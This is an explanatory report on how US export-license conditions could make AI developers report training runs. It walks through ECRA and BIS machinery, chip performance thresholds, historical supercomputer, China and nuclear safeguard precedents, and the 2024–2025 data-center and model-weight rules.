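# Export license conditions as leverage over AI developers' reporting and conduct

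## What an export license is, and why it might bind an AI developer

An export license is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a foreign country or a foreign person. Governments have long licensed exports of weapons and nuclear equipment, and since October 2022 the United States has extended its licensing of the advanced chips that train and run AI systems. A license often comes with duties for the holder, such as keeping the goods secure or reporting who uses them.

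Those duties bear on relations between rival states. The United States and China might each want warning when the other side begins an unusually large training run, or when one of its AI systems causes a serious incident. Diplomats use the term "confidence-building measures" for steps, such as notification or inspection, that rivals take to reduce each other's fear of hidden activity. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Each government could keep that promise on its own because it owned the missiles and gave the launch orders.

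The US government has no such position in AI. Private companies build the most capable systems, decide when to train them and are the first to learn when something goes wrong. A president who promised Beijing notice of training runs would be promising information the government may not have. To keep the promise, the government would need a way to make companies report on time and truthfully, including when reporting hurts them. Congress could write a new statute for this. Export licensing is another option because its statute already exists and many of the companies want something it controls.

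### The legal machinery

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorizes US export controls on civilian goods and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers those controls and writes the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

The act covers commodities, software and technology, and the United States Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019) defines three ways such items can move. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country, and this third definition extends US control past delivery. For example, a data center in Malaysia may need US permission to sell its chips to the firm next door,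 even though the chips stay in Malaysia.

US export jurisdiction depends on the item. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules cover everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it now is, and certain foreign-made goods that are the direct product of US technology or software. The foreign-made category matters a great deal for AI because factories in Taiwan make most of the leading chips.

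An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Letting an engineer read the code on a screen can count as a release, and so can a conversation. The rule does not cover object code, the compiled version that a machine runs. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons, but many employees on work visas do, so the rule can apply to a company's own staff. The Commerce Department's June 2026 directive to the AI developer Anthropic covered foreign nationals inside the country, including Anthropic's own staff, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm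 Greenberg Traurig.

ECRA gives the Secretary of Commerce powers that together make bargaining possible. The Secretary can require a license, attach conditions to it, and suspend or revoke it. A license condition is a duty the holder must meet to keep the license valid, and the act allows conditions on foreign persons as well as Americans. The Secretary can also create license exceptions, which are standing permissions to export on stated terms without applying for a license. Some exceptions carry their own duties. Of the two written for AI chips, Notified Advanced Computing requires notification to BIS and Advanced Computing Authorized does not, according to a rule in the Federal Register.

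BIS can also act against a single firm. The act provides for telling people "individually by specific notice" that they need a license, which BIS does through what exporters call an is-informed letter. The letter names a company and an export, and the requirement applies to that company without any general rule. BIS can also change general rules quickly, as in January 2026, when it revised its policy on chip sales to China under an ECRA exemption from the usual notice and public comment.

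The act authorizes broad control over exports, reexports and transfers, but it covers only a short list of other activities by Americans, including those related to nuclear explosive devices, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons. Training an AI model is not on the list in the 2019 text. The Secretary may demand only information that is necessary to carry out the act. A duty to report training runs would therefore most likely have to be tied to an export.

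The act's purposes are less of an obstacle. They include furthering US foreign policy and carrying out obligations under international agreements, so a lawyer could cite them if the United States ever signed an agreement on AI notification.

### Which chips count as advanced

BIS sorts AI chips mainly by a number called total processing performance (TPP). The formula, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), is:

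TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and these operations make up most of a neural network's computation. The factor of 2 is there because manufacturers' datasheets count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. Bit length is the size in bits of the numbers being multiplied.

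Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two, so MacTOPS is about 494.5, and:

2 × 494.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the bit length halves, so the result hardly changes. If the results differ, the highest one counts. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high that depend on "sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros in the data, but the formula excludes those figures.

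The main threshold in the 2023 rule is a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score. A second test covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance per square millimeter is high enough, since a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips to match a large one.

The same unit can describe a whole data center. A November 2026 BIS rule on remote access, meaning the use of chips over a network without possessing them, sets a threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s. TPP measures what hardware could do, not whether anyone is using it to train a model or what the model can do, so a government that wants to know those things has to ask about them separately.

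### One shipment, from application to delivery

Suppose a US supplier sells 1,000 H100s to a Malaysian-owned company, which will install them in Malaysia and rent them out to AI developers.

The supplier first works out whether it needs a license. It has needed one since November 19, 2026, because BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where these chips require a license. If the buyer's parent company were Chinese, the supplier would have needed a license even before that date, wherever the buyer was located. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) traces that requirement to November 2023. The supplier cannot use the Notified Advanced Computing exception, because its 2023 text excludes chips as powerful as the H100 that their maker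 designs or markets for data centers.

So the supplier applies through BIS's online system, naming the parties, describing the end use and stating the order's aggregate TPP, which here is about 15.8 million. The regulations required applicants to state aggregate TPP as of August 2026, according to the text on CustomsMobile. BIS may require much more. For H200-class chips bound for China, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the applicant to list remote users from China and seven other places, and to send samples of each shipment to an independent American laboratory.

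The timetable in BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* then runs as follows:

1. Within nine days BIS checks the classification and either decides the case, returns the application, asks for more information or refers the application to other departments, chiefly Defense, State and Energy.
2. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that stays silent counts as having no objection.
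3. If the departments disagree, the case climbs through an operating committee, an advisory committee and a cabinet-level review board, and can end with the president.
4. BIS must resolve the application or refer it to the president within 90 days.

An application can take longer than 90 days because the count leaves out some periods, including those in which BIS and the applicant bargain. It excludes the time the applicant spends considering conditions BIS has proposed. It can also exclude a pre-license check, in which US officials establish whether the buyer is real and reliable, and the time another government takes to give assurances about how the buyer will use the goods. If BIS intends to refuse, it must tell the applicant what changes, if any, would make it reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond, and BIS may suspend the count while the two sides negotiate and the foreign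 parties agree.

BIS might approve the sale on the condition that the Malaysian company report every six months which customers used more than a set amount of computing power. The supplier, as the licensee, is responsible for meeting the terms of the license, except where BIS has directed a term at someone else. It must send the condition to the Malaysian company in writing and, if the license requires it, get a written acknowledgment. The license covers only the items, parties and end use that the supplier described in its application, and a false statement there on a material point makes the license void from the day of issue.

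Once the chips ship, BIS can stop them in transit or order their return. After delivery, it can send officials to check that the chips are where they should be, but only as far as Malaysian law and cooperation allow. The license is generally valid for four years, and BIS may revise, suspend or revoke it without notice.

Under the regulations, a license's conditions stop binding both the exporter and the foreign buyer if the chips later become eligible for a license exception or no longer need a license. The reporting duty in this example would end that day, even if the Malaysian company still had all the same chips and customers.

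### Where the leverage comes from

A company accepts a condition because it wants the authorization. Leverage here means how much the company would lose without the authorization, compared with the cost of complying. That loss is measured against the company's next best option. If the Malaysian operator would earn $50 million from the H100s and $45 million from chips that need no license, refusing costs it $5 million, so it will turn down any condition that costs more than that.

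The burden of compliance is easy to underestimate because filing a report every six months takes little work. But a developer that tells a government which model it is training, on how many chips and with what failures, exposes its product plans and may frighten customers, particularly if the information might reach a foreign state. A company that willingly accepts inspections of its physical security could still refuse to discuss its training runs.

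Leverage is also greatest before delivery, when the company could still be denied the chips. After delivery, its incentive to comply depends on the chance of detection, the size of the penalty and the value of future licenses. A firm that has bought all the chips it needs is therefore much freer to neglect its reports than one that must buy each new generation.

A license condition may also put pressure on the wrong company. In the Malaysian example, the supplier holds the license, the data center operator receives the chips, and the AI developer is only the operator's customer. BIS can require the operator to collect information from the developer as a condition of the license. But if the developer refuses, the supplier's and operator's businesses suffer first, and the developer may rent chips elsewhere.

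### Four kinds of bargain

The United States has exchanged, or offered to exchange, export authorizations for promises in at least four ways, which differ in who makes the promise and what the promise secures.

A buyer with vetted status, called a validated end user (VEU), goes through one thorough review and itself takes on continuing duties. It can then receive listed goods without a separate license for each shipment. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which accompanied a January 2025 rule that BIS never enforced and has now rescinded, mentions ownership, cybersecurity and personnel requirements for such buyers. A company that lost this status would lose convenience and speed, which may matter a lot to a firm building data centers on a tight schedule.

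With a government assurance, the importing state promises the exporting state how the buyer will hold and use the goods. The buyer is then bound only as tightly as its own government chooses. This may suit a state with firm control over its data centers, but it leaves Washington relying on another government to supervise the buyer.

An exemption in return for reporting lifts the license requirement only for those who report. Under the November 2026 rule, sales to American-owned buyers in the five newly listed countries need no license if the seller files certain reports. The seller can decline and apply for a license instead, so the leverage is limited to the delay and uncertainty that the seller avoids by reporting. According to Morrison Foerster, the duty to report falls on the exporter, reexporter or transferor, which again may not be the AI developer.

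In the fourth bargain, the government imposes a license requirement on a company's product and lifts it once the company makes commitments, as happened with Anthropic's models in June 2026. The developer itself is the target, and its potential loss is large and immediate. The bargain is weaker after the requirement is lifted, because the government no longer has a license to attach conditions to. The commitments then depend on a contract, the company's word, or fear that the government will impose the restriction again.

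### From the developer to a rival state

For any of these bargains to become a confidence-building measure, the developer must have a duty to report to the licensing government, perhaps through a chip supplier or a data center, and that government must have a duty to notify the rival state. The rival must then find the notice credible enough to change what it does. Any one of these conditions can fail even if the others are met.

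License conditions can bind a developer only if it needs an export license. A developer that trains its model in Texas, on chips bought in the United States and with no foreign nationals handling controlled technology, may never need one. A developer that does have a duty to report may still report late or falsely, and enforcement then depends on whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can find out.

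Even if the reports arrive and are accurate, the US government might not share them, because they contain trade secrets or because relations with China have worsened. A license condition obliges a company to inform the US government but doesn't oblige the government to inform anyone else. That obligation would require a separate agreement between the two countries.

The rival's trust is perhaps the hardest to secure, because Beijing would be relying on a system built largely to deny it chips. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of arms-embargoed destinations, and BIS (2026) presented its November rule as a way to stop remote computing from circumventing restrictions on American technology. Beijing would also know that BIS can revoke a license without notice, and that dropping the license requirement would release the company from the license's conditions.

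## Earlier licenses that required inspection: supercomputers, Chinese factories and nuclear fuel

US export licenses required inspections long before BIS wrote rules for AI chips. Starting in the 1980s, American officials required security plans for supercomputer sales, and in 2004 China agreed to procedures for US officials to visit its factories. For decades, nuclear suppliers have sold reactors and fuel on condition that international inspectors may check how the buyer uses them. All these arrangements put the duties on the buyer, so a government that wants reports from its own AI companies can't simply copy them. But they are good evidence of what buyers will accept and how much officials end up checking.

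### A weather computer in New Delhi

In the mid-1980s India wanted an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The machine could also help design nuclear weapons, and some Americans feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union. In December 1986, after a year of deadlock, negotiators reached a tentative agreement on safeguards for the $15 million sale, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*.

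India had asked for the two-processor Cray X-MP/24, which Washington thought too powerful to release. *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the two governments signed agreements in October 1987 only after India accepted a less powerful model. A month later, an Indian minister told the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (1987), that the smaller X-MP/14 met India's needs and that the two governments would consult regularly so that later exports kept pace with the technology.

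The computer went to a weather forecasting center in New Delhi and stayed under direct US security until 1994, according to Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray*. The limits on its use seem to have been enforced. Cray officials cited complaints in the Indian press that "American highhandedness" had kept Indian aeronautical engineers from using the machine, according to *delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery* (2021), a page on a Cray history website. Cray had an interest in showing that its safeguards worked, but the complaints are more believable because they came from the Indian side.

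### What the buyer signed

By the 1990s, US officials could choose from up to 36 safeguard conditions. The US House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers* lists several, including daily inspection of usage logs and a quarterly audit by an independent consultant. The plan could also include access for the vendor's own staff, as Cray said of a sale to Israeli universities, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*.

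BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* sets out a later standard plan for the buyer to sign. The buyer promises not to use the computer for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or for missiles, and may not move or upgrade it without permission. The buyer's security staff must approve every user, remove any program that violates the license, and keep usage logs for at least two years. US officials may inspect on short notice, read the logs and analyze the programs.

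The plan also bans remote use unless BIS authorizes it, and defines "computational access" as the ability to create, load or run a program. Someone who only enters transactions into an approved program, such as a bank clerk, does not have computational access. A similar distinction at an AI data center could separate customers who send questions to a finished model from those who can start a training run.

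Remote users with full access might each have to sign an addendum, according to BIS's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*. For universities, military buyers and very powerful machines in higher-risk countries, BIS would usually want the buyer's government to certify the plan too. The exporter could brief that government but could not handle the signed document, which went from the buyer to its own government and then to the US embassy. Presumably BIS did not want the document handled by a seller with an interest in completing the sale.

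The plan produced few reports to the US government. The buyer had to report security breaches immediately to the exporter's representatives, and it kept the logs until somebody asked for them. The plan gave the US government a right to inspect, but it was of little use unless officials exercised that right.

By the late 1990s, Commerce officials did little monitoring. They told congressional auditors that they might have reviewed computer logs in the past but no longer did, that they had made no short-notice visits, and that they monitored no machines remotely. They regarded monitoring as the exporter's responsibility. The Select Committee, which reported these statements, was critical of looser controls on China, but the admissions came from the officials themselves. The committee added that the officials who made visits had no specific computer training and could do little more than confirm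 where a machine was.

Even these limited visits were hard to complete. Congress required a check on each of 390 high-performance computers exported in fiscal year 1998. Commerce had completed 104 checks, or about 27 percent, when the congressional audit agency GAO counted them for its report *Export Controls*. Commerce called all 104 favorable.

BIS, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, estimated in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) that a usage log would take five minutes and a monthly report half an hour, so the paperwork was not the obstacle.

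### Refusals and rising thresholds

A sale could fall through if the buyer refused the terms. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) examined a procedure under which exporters notified the government of planned computer sales to higher-risk countries. Agencies allowed 828 exports without a license and required license applications for another 101. Of those 101 applications, Commerce approved 16, denied 6 and returned 79 without action, which in practice blocks the export.

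But a buyer could also avoid inspection by waiting for the rules to loosen. US reviewers opposed the sale of a supercomputer to a secret Israeli military site because no American could inspect the site. The government then raised the performance level at which a sale required a security plan, so the sale could go ahead with the site still closed, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*.

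The threshold rose very quickly. It stood at 195 million theoretical operations per second in May 1992 and at 1,500 million in February 1994. In January 1996 the US dropped the "supercomputer" category altogether and let civilian buyers in India and China have machines of up to 7,000 million without a license. That was about 36 times the 1992 level. (An H100 performs roughly 140,000 times as many operations per second as a machine at the 1996 limit, though on shorter numbers.)

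Each increase in the threshold also released earlier buyers from their license conditions. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), which raised the threshold to 1,500 million, included the provision that ends a license's conditions once the goods no longer need a license. This may be why American security in New Delhi ended that year.

### American officials in Chinese factories

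China had refused checks on delivered goods since the early 1980s, citing sovereignty. The Select Committee observed that the refusal did China little harm because the United States kept approving computer exports.

In June 1998 China agreed to cooperate with checks, on terms the committee considered useless. China treated American requests as non-binding and insisted that one of its ministries do the checking. US embassy staff could attend only by invitation, and no check could take place more than six months after a computer arrived. By mid-November Commerce had completed one check.

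A 1996 sale shows how little the paperwork could prove. A Hong Kong reseller sold a Sun Microsystems computer that ended up with a buyer linked to the Chinese military. This came to light without an inspection, when an official asked the embassy about the supposed buyer. The Chinese trade ministry concluded that the end-use statements were fictitious and that the institute named as the recipient did not exist, but it declined to help recover the computer. Sun pursued the matter, and the computer was back in the United States by November 1997.

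A firmer arrangement followed in April 2004, when the two governments exchanged letters on an end-use visit understanding. Its text is classified. The official summary, *JCCT outcomes and signing descriptions* (2004), describes procedures for visits and a channel for settling disputes about them. Some of the mechanics are public through GAO's *Export Controls* (2008):

1. For licensed goods worth more than $50,000, the exporter obtains a statement from China's Ministry of Commerce that identifies the buyer, the goods and their use.
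2. After delivery, US officials visit the site and inspect the goods or the records of what happened to them.
3. They confirm that the goods are in the right place and serve the stated purpose, and write down any evasive answers.

Commerce Under Secretary Kenneth Juster said openly in October 2004 that only countries that gave inspectors access would get more flexible licensing. By then, American teams were making visits in China without resistance and had found no diversions, according to *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004). That verdict was early and self-interested, because it came six months into an agreement that Juster's own department had negotiated.

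Commerce approved 1,466 licenses for semiconductor equipment and materials to China in fiscal years 2002 through 2007, and 903 of them required a check after shipment. This record is harder to judge than the earlier one because Commerce would not let GAO publish how many checks took place, arguing that the figure would help violators, but GAO wrote that such checks "remain limited".

### The validated end users of 2007

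In June 2007 BIS introduced its validated end user (VEU) program, which put the duties on the factory in China instead of on the American exporter. BIS later adapted the program for AI data centers.

Applicants named the goods they wanted and the sites where they would use them. They certified that the use would be civilian and agreed in advance to on-site reviews by US officials. An interagency committee had to approve each company unanimously but could revoke its status by majority vote. The status had no expiry date. BIS also sent each company a private letter with further conditions, which could require customer screening or limit the kinds of chips the factory made with the equipment. BIS planned to review each company's record every six months, using company reports, trade data and intelligence. The committee could then order a visit.

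BIS approved the first five companies in October 2007. It insisted that none was strictly a Chinese company. Two were subsidiaries of American firms, two were joint ventures with part-Chinese ownership, and one traded on the New York and Hong Kong stock exchanges. The first test of whether Chinese industry would accept American inspection therefore involved firms with strong foreign ties.

In the same month, China's Ministry of Commerce forbade companies in China to host foreign officials for export-control investigations without its permission. A factory that had promised the US government access now needed the ministry's permission to provide it. China also asked the United States not to approve any more companies until the two governments had agreed on terms for the visits.

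BIS relied instead on the 2004 understanding. In April 2008 it asked the five companies to obtain Chinese government statements for their shipments, although the program's rules did not require them and its appeal was less paperwork. Some suppliers kept using ordinary licenses to avoid this extra step. By June 2008, only one of the three companies approved for semiconductor goods had received any goods under the program. The program accounted for about 6 percent of US exports of chipmaking equipment to China.

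GAO recommended suspending the program in China until the two governments reached a specific agreement on visits. Commerce replied that the 2004 understanding already allowed them, but admitted that its procedures were cumbersome. In December 2008 BIS said it had recently carried out checks in China under the existing framework but was considering suspending the program. According to the US-China Business Council's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China*, the program survived because the Chinese ministry agreed to site visits in early 2009. BIS approved another company that April.

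A rival state let American officials into the country in return for exports. But its government hosted the visits, and a company's promise of access had little effect until that government agreed.

### Nuclear fuel and international inspectors

Buyers of nuclear technology answer to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as well as to the supplier. The IAEA applies "safeguards", a system of accounting and inspection meant to detect whether nuclear material is diverted from peaceful use.

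Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires an agreement with the buyer's government before American companies can export reactors or fuel. Since 1978 the act has required buyer states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, known as full-scope safeguards, even at plants that received nothing from the United States. The controls on supplied material last as long as the buyer has it, even if the agreement ends, and the United States can demand the material back if the buyer explodes a nuclear device.

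Under full-scope safeguards, plant operators measure and record their nuclear material and report to their own government. The government sends accounts and plant designs to the IAEA, whose inspectors compare them with what they find on site. Inspectors also use seals and cameras to monitor the plant between visits. The IAEA's agreement is with the state, so the state has to bind its operators through domestic law.

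In 1963 the United States agreed to fuel India's Tarapur power station, north of Bombay. Congress demanded full-scope safeguards in 1978, and India refused to accept them. The dispute ended in 1982 with an arrangement for France to supply the fuel instead. India kept the Tarapur reactors running, and most of the plants it had built without foreign help stayed closed to inspectors.

In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, closed much of this gap by making full-scope safeguards a condition of new supply to states without recognized nuclear weapons status. The group's guidelines are not legally binding, and in 2008 it exempted India. In return India agreed to separate its civilian and military plants and put the civilian ones under safeguards. India had refused full-scope safeguards for decades, which left it with very limited access to foreign nuclear technology,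 and the terms it eventually got kept its weapons program outside inspection.

Inspections of declared sites can also miss undeclared activity. Iraq had accepted full-scope safeguards but still ran a secret enrichment program, and inspectors discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA's members responded with the 1997 Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that adopt it.

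### What carries over to AI chips

The safeguard plan's rules on access carry over most easily. In August 2026, BIS regulations still required a signed plan for high-performance computers bound for higher-risk countries, according to CustomsMobile, so BIS would not have to invent the rules. Data center operators already track their customers' use to bill them, so keeping logs would add little cost. Reading the logs would take more work, because a large AI data center may have tens of thousands of chips and many customers whose code is a trade secret, while an inspector in New Delhi had one machine to watch.

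Nuclear accounting applies less well to AI chips. Inspectors can check what an operator tells them about its uranium by weighing the material and testing its composition. They can count chips too, but a chip that has trained a dangerous model looks the same as one that has forecast the weather. Evidence of how chips were used is mainly in records that the operator controls, and a deceptive operator could alter those records or use an undeclared data center.

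Reactors also need fresh fuel every year or two, which gives the supplier repeated chances to withhold it. Chips run for years without resupply, and the supercomputer thresholds show how fast a government can stop controlling an older generation of hardware.

Other suppliers mattered in every case. The 1992 supercomputer controls depended on an arrangement with Japan, the other major exporter, and French fuel let India avoid American terms. For semiconductor equipment, the United States had only the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 exporting states that told each other about sales they had refused. GAO noted that members could still make sales that other members had refused.

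The nuclear system also has a precedent for binding the supplier's own industry. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the United States, as a recognized nuclear weapons state, to accept safeguards. Other countries objected that inspections would burden their companies but spare their American competitors, so in 1967 President Johnson offered to open US civilian plants to inspection as well. The resulting agreement took effect in 1980. The IAEA may choose plants from an American list that leaves out sites of direct national security significance, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires the operators of chosen plants to file reports and admit inspectors.

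American companies have that duty under domestic nuclear regulation, even if they export nothing. Training an AI model in the US requires no federal license, unlike running a nuclear plant.

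## Validated end-user status for data centers, 2024–2025

In October 2024 BIS opened its validated end user (VEU) program, begun in 2007 with companies in China, to data centers that wanted American AI chips. In January 2025 it made the program part of a worldwide licensing system known as the AI diffusion rule. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

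Both rules put the duties on the data center's owner or operator, so BIS would have learned a great deal about the buildings, chips and guards but very little about the AI developers whose models ran there.

### What a data center disclosed under the 2024 program

BIS published the program's terms in the Federal Register (2024). The program covered countries where AI chips already required a license, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but not China or other arms-embargoed countries. Approval covered AI chips and most other controlled equipment a data center needed.

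In its application the operator had to supply:

- its ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and its dealings with governments, militaries and companies on US restricted lists
- its current and potential customers, unless a law or other exceptional circumstances prevented this
- its plans for guarding the building, vetting staff, controlling network access and logging use
- an account of how much computing power each kind of use would need
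- a plan for keeping Chinese equipment and vendors out of its supply chain.

A committee from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments reviewed the application and considered whether the host government had given assurances that the technology would be safe there. An operator therefore had to persuade its own government to approach Washington.

Approval came in a letter, with conditions that the committee set according to the risk. The conditions could require the operator to bar anyone working for a company on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that face special license requirements. They could also limit how much computing power the operator sold to customers from countries of concern. The rule set no figure for that limit, so it could vary from letter to letter.

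Every applicant agreed in advance to on-site reviews by US officials. The host government had to support the application from the start, so it was less likely to obstruct these reviews than China's government had been in 2007.

The operator had to report twice a year on its stock of chips, when each delivery arrived and who received it. It also had to explain how its computing power was being used, list its customers and describe what each was doing.

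This last duty came closest to giving BIS information about AI development. Suppose a developer rented 20,000 chips in Abu Dhabi on January 2 for a four-month training run. The operator's next report would name the developer and describe the work, but it would not be due until July 15, more than two months after the run ended. The rule also didn't specify how detailed the description should be, so "training a language model" might have been enough.

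BIS expected only about ten applications. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers*, companies could apply immediately, although BIS was still working on further rules for the program.

### Three groups of countries

BIS issued those further rules in January 2025 in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Until then, a company could ship any number of H100s to a Malaysian-owned buyer in Malaysia without a license. The new rule required a license for such chips worldwide, with exceptions that varied by country.

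Eighteen destinations, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, got the easiest terms. Companies based there could go on buying chips without a license if they signed a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. The seller had to send BIS the certificate only if the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

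For China, Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, BIS kept its policy of refusing nearly all applications.

Buyers in the remaining countries faced intermediate restrictions. Each could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, under an exception that required certificates and notices to BIS. For larger orders, the seller needed a license, which BIS would normally grant until the country had used up its allocation and refuse after that.

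The allocation was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 through 2027. An H100 scores about 15,800, so:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

A country could receive up to 100,000 chips, rather than 50,000, if its government gave the United States suitable security assurances. The limit applied to the total installed under licenses since the start of 2025, excluding chips that had broken or left the country.

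### Universal and national status

A limit of 50,000 chips per country over three years was tight for anyone planning a large data center. Companies could get around it by obtaining validated end-user (VEU) status, which BIS now split into two kinds.

Universal status was open to companies based in the United States or the 18 favored destinations. A single approval allowed a company to build data centers anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. BIS aimed to decide complete applications within 30 days. It also promised not to demand anything beyond the published requirements for approval, though it could add conditions later when the company moved chips into a new country. The tailored letters of 2024 had given BIS much more freedom to ask for things such as reports on training.

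In return the company had to keep most of its computing power close to home:

- No more than 25 percent could be outside the United States and the 18 destinations.
- No more than 7 percent could be in any one country outside that group.
- An American company had to keep at least half in the United States.

An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could put up to 500,000 of them abroad, including up to 250,000 outside the favored group of countries, of which up to 70,000 could be in Malaysia. The count included parent companies and subsidiaries, so a firm could not avoid the limits by setting up a new company in Kuala Lumpur. It could raise its limits by building more capacity in the United States.

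Companies from anywhere except Macau and arms-embargoed countries could apply for national status, and each approval covered one country. The holder got its own allocation there, which rose from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 5,064 million (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the 320,000 figure. BIS set the allocations to keep each company about a year behind the cluster size that BIS thought the most advanced models would need.

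According to BIS, these chips did not count toward the country's 50,000-chip limit. A company with national status could therefore obtain more than six times as many chips as all the ordinary license holders in its country combined.

That difference gave BIS considerable leverage, and the schedule of rising chip limits prolonged it. A company allowed 40,000 chips at first and 320,000 two years later had a strong reason to keep filing reports, since BIS could revoke its status at any time.

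The rule was less clear about the host government's role. One passage made national status depend on an arrangement between that government and the United States, while another said only that the United States might seek assurances first.

### Security standards and reports

Data centers with either status had to meet the standards of FedRAMP High, the US government's program for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. Core server areas could not have windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

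The operator could not give unescorted access to former employees of the Chinese government, military or intelligence services. Former employees of Chinese companies needed extra vetting. The operator also had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese firms, and report Chinese shareholdings and loans. Very small stakes in a company listed on an American or allied stock exchange were exempt. The same restrictions applied to the other countries under arms embargoes.

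Twice a year, the company had to give BIS a count of its chips for each facility, including those it had lost, scrapped or resold. Holders of universal status had to give 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new data center and 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. Any theft, loss or tampering in transit had to be reported to BIS within 30 days.

Applicants for national status also had to explain how they could verify that the chips had stayed in the country. BIS suggested measuring "ping times", the delay before a chip's server answers a message from a secure server nearby. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is within 300 kilometers of the secure server. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because network congestion also causes delays.

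In the new reports, operators no longer had to describe how their computing power was being used or what each customer was doing, both of which BIS had asked for three months earlier. National holders still had to list their customers, but universal holders, which included the largest American cloud companies, did not.

BIS could still have found out in some cases, because operators had to log usage, keep their records for five years and produce them on request. But supercomputer buyers had also kept logs in the 1990s, and Commerce officials had stopped reading them.

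### The control on closed model weights

The diffusion rule also put AI models themselves on the control list for the first time. A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. BIS created a classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 mathematical operations. (An ECCN is an export control classification number, the label that determines which license rules apply to an item.)

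The rule includes a way to count operations. In a simple model where every weight helps process every piece of data, training takes about:

operations = 6 × N × D

Training a model takes roughly 6ND operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with 1 trillion weights trained on 17 trillion word fragments therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^26. 50,000 H100s running together at 40 percent of their peak speed would need about two months to do this. A country could therefore have crossed the 10^26 threshold within its ordinary allocation, but only if one buyer obtained nearly all of it.

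Exporting controlled weights required a license for every destination, with an exception for companies based in the United States and the 18 favored destinations. Those companies could store the weights anywhere except Macau and countries under an arms embargo, provided the facility was secure enough. BIS would normally refuse applications for anyone else. The license requirement also covered weights that foreign developers trained abroad on chips subject to US jurisdiction.

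Two groups of models were exempt. One was open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. BIS judged that their benefits, including to independent safety researchers, outweighed their risks for the time being. The other was closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model, since a spy would gain little by stealing a model weaker than one already available for free. The effective threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved.

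Weights stored abroad had to be on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data. The company also had to review every interface that led to the weights, directly or indirectly, and limit how fast data could leave through it. If someone could extract the full weights through an interface in six months or less, the interface had to be narrow and thoroughly reviewed. For a model whose weights fill one terabyte, this stricter requirement would apply to any connection that allowed more than about 63 kilobytes per second, since six months is about 15.8 million seconds.

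These were serious protections against theft, but they didn't require a developer to tell BIS much. The developer could decide for itself whether its model met the threshold. Asking BIS for a ruling, which would presumably mean disclosing how it had trained the model, was optional.

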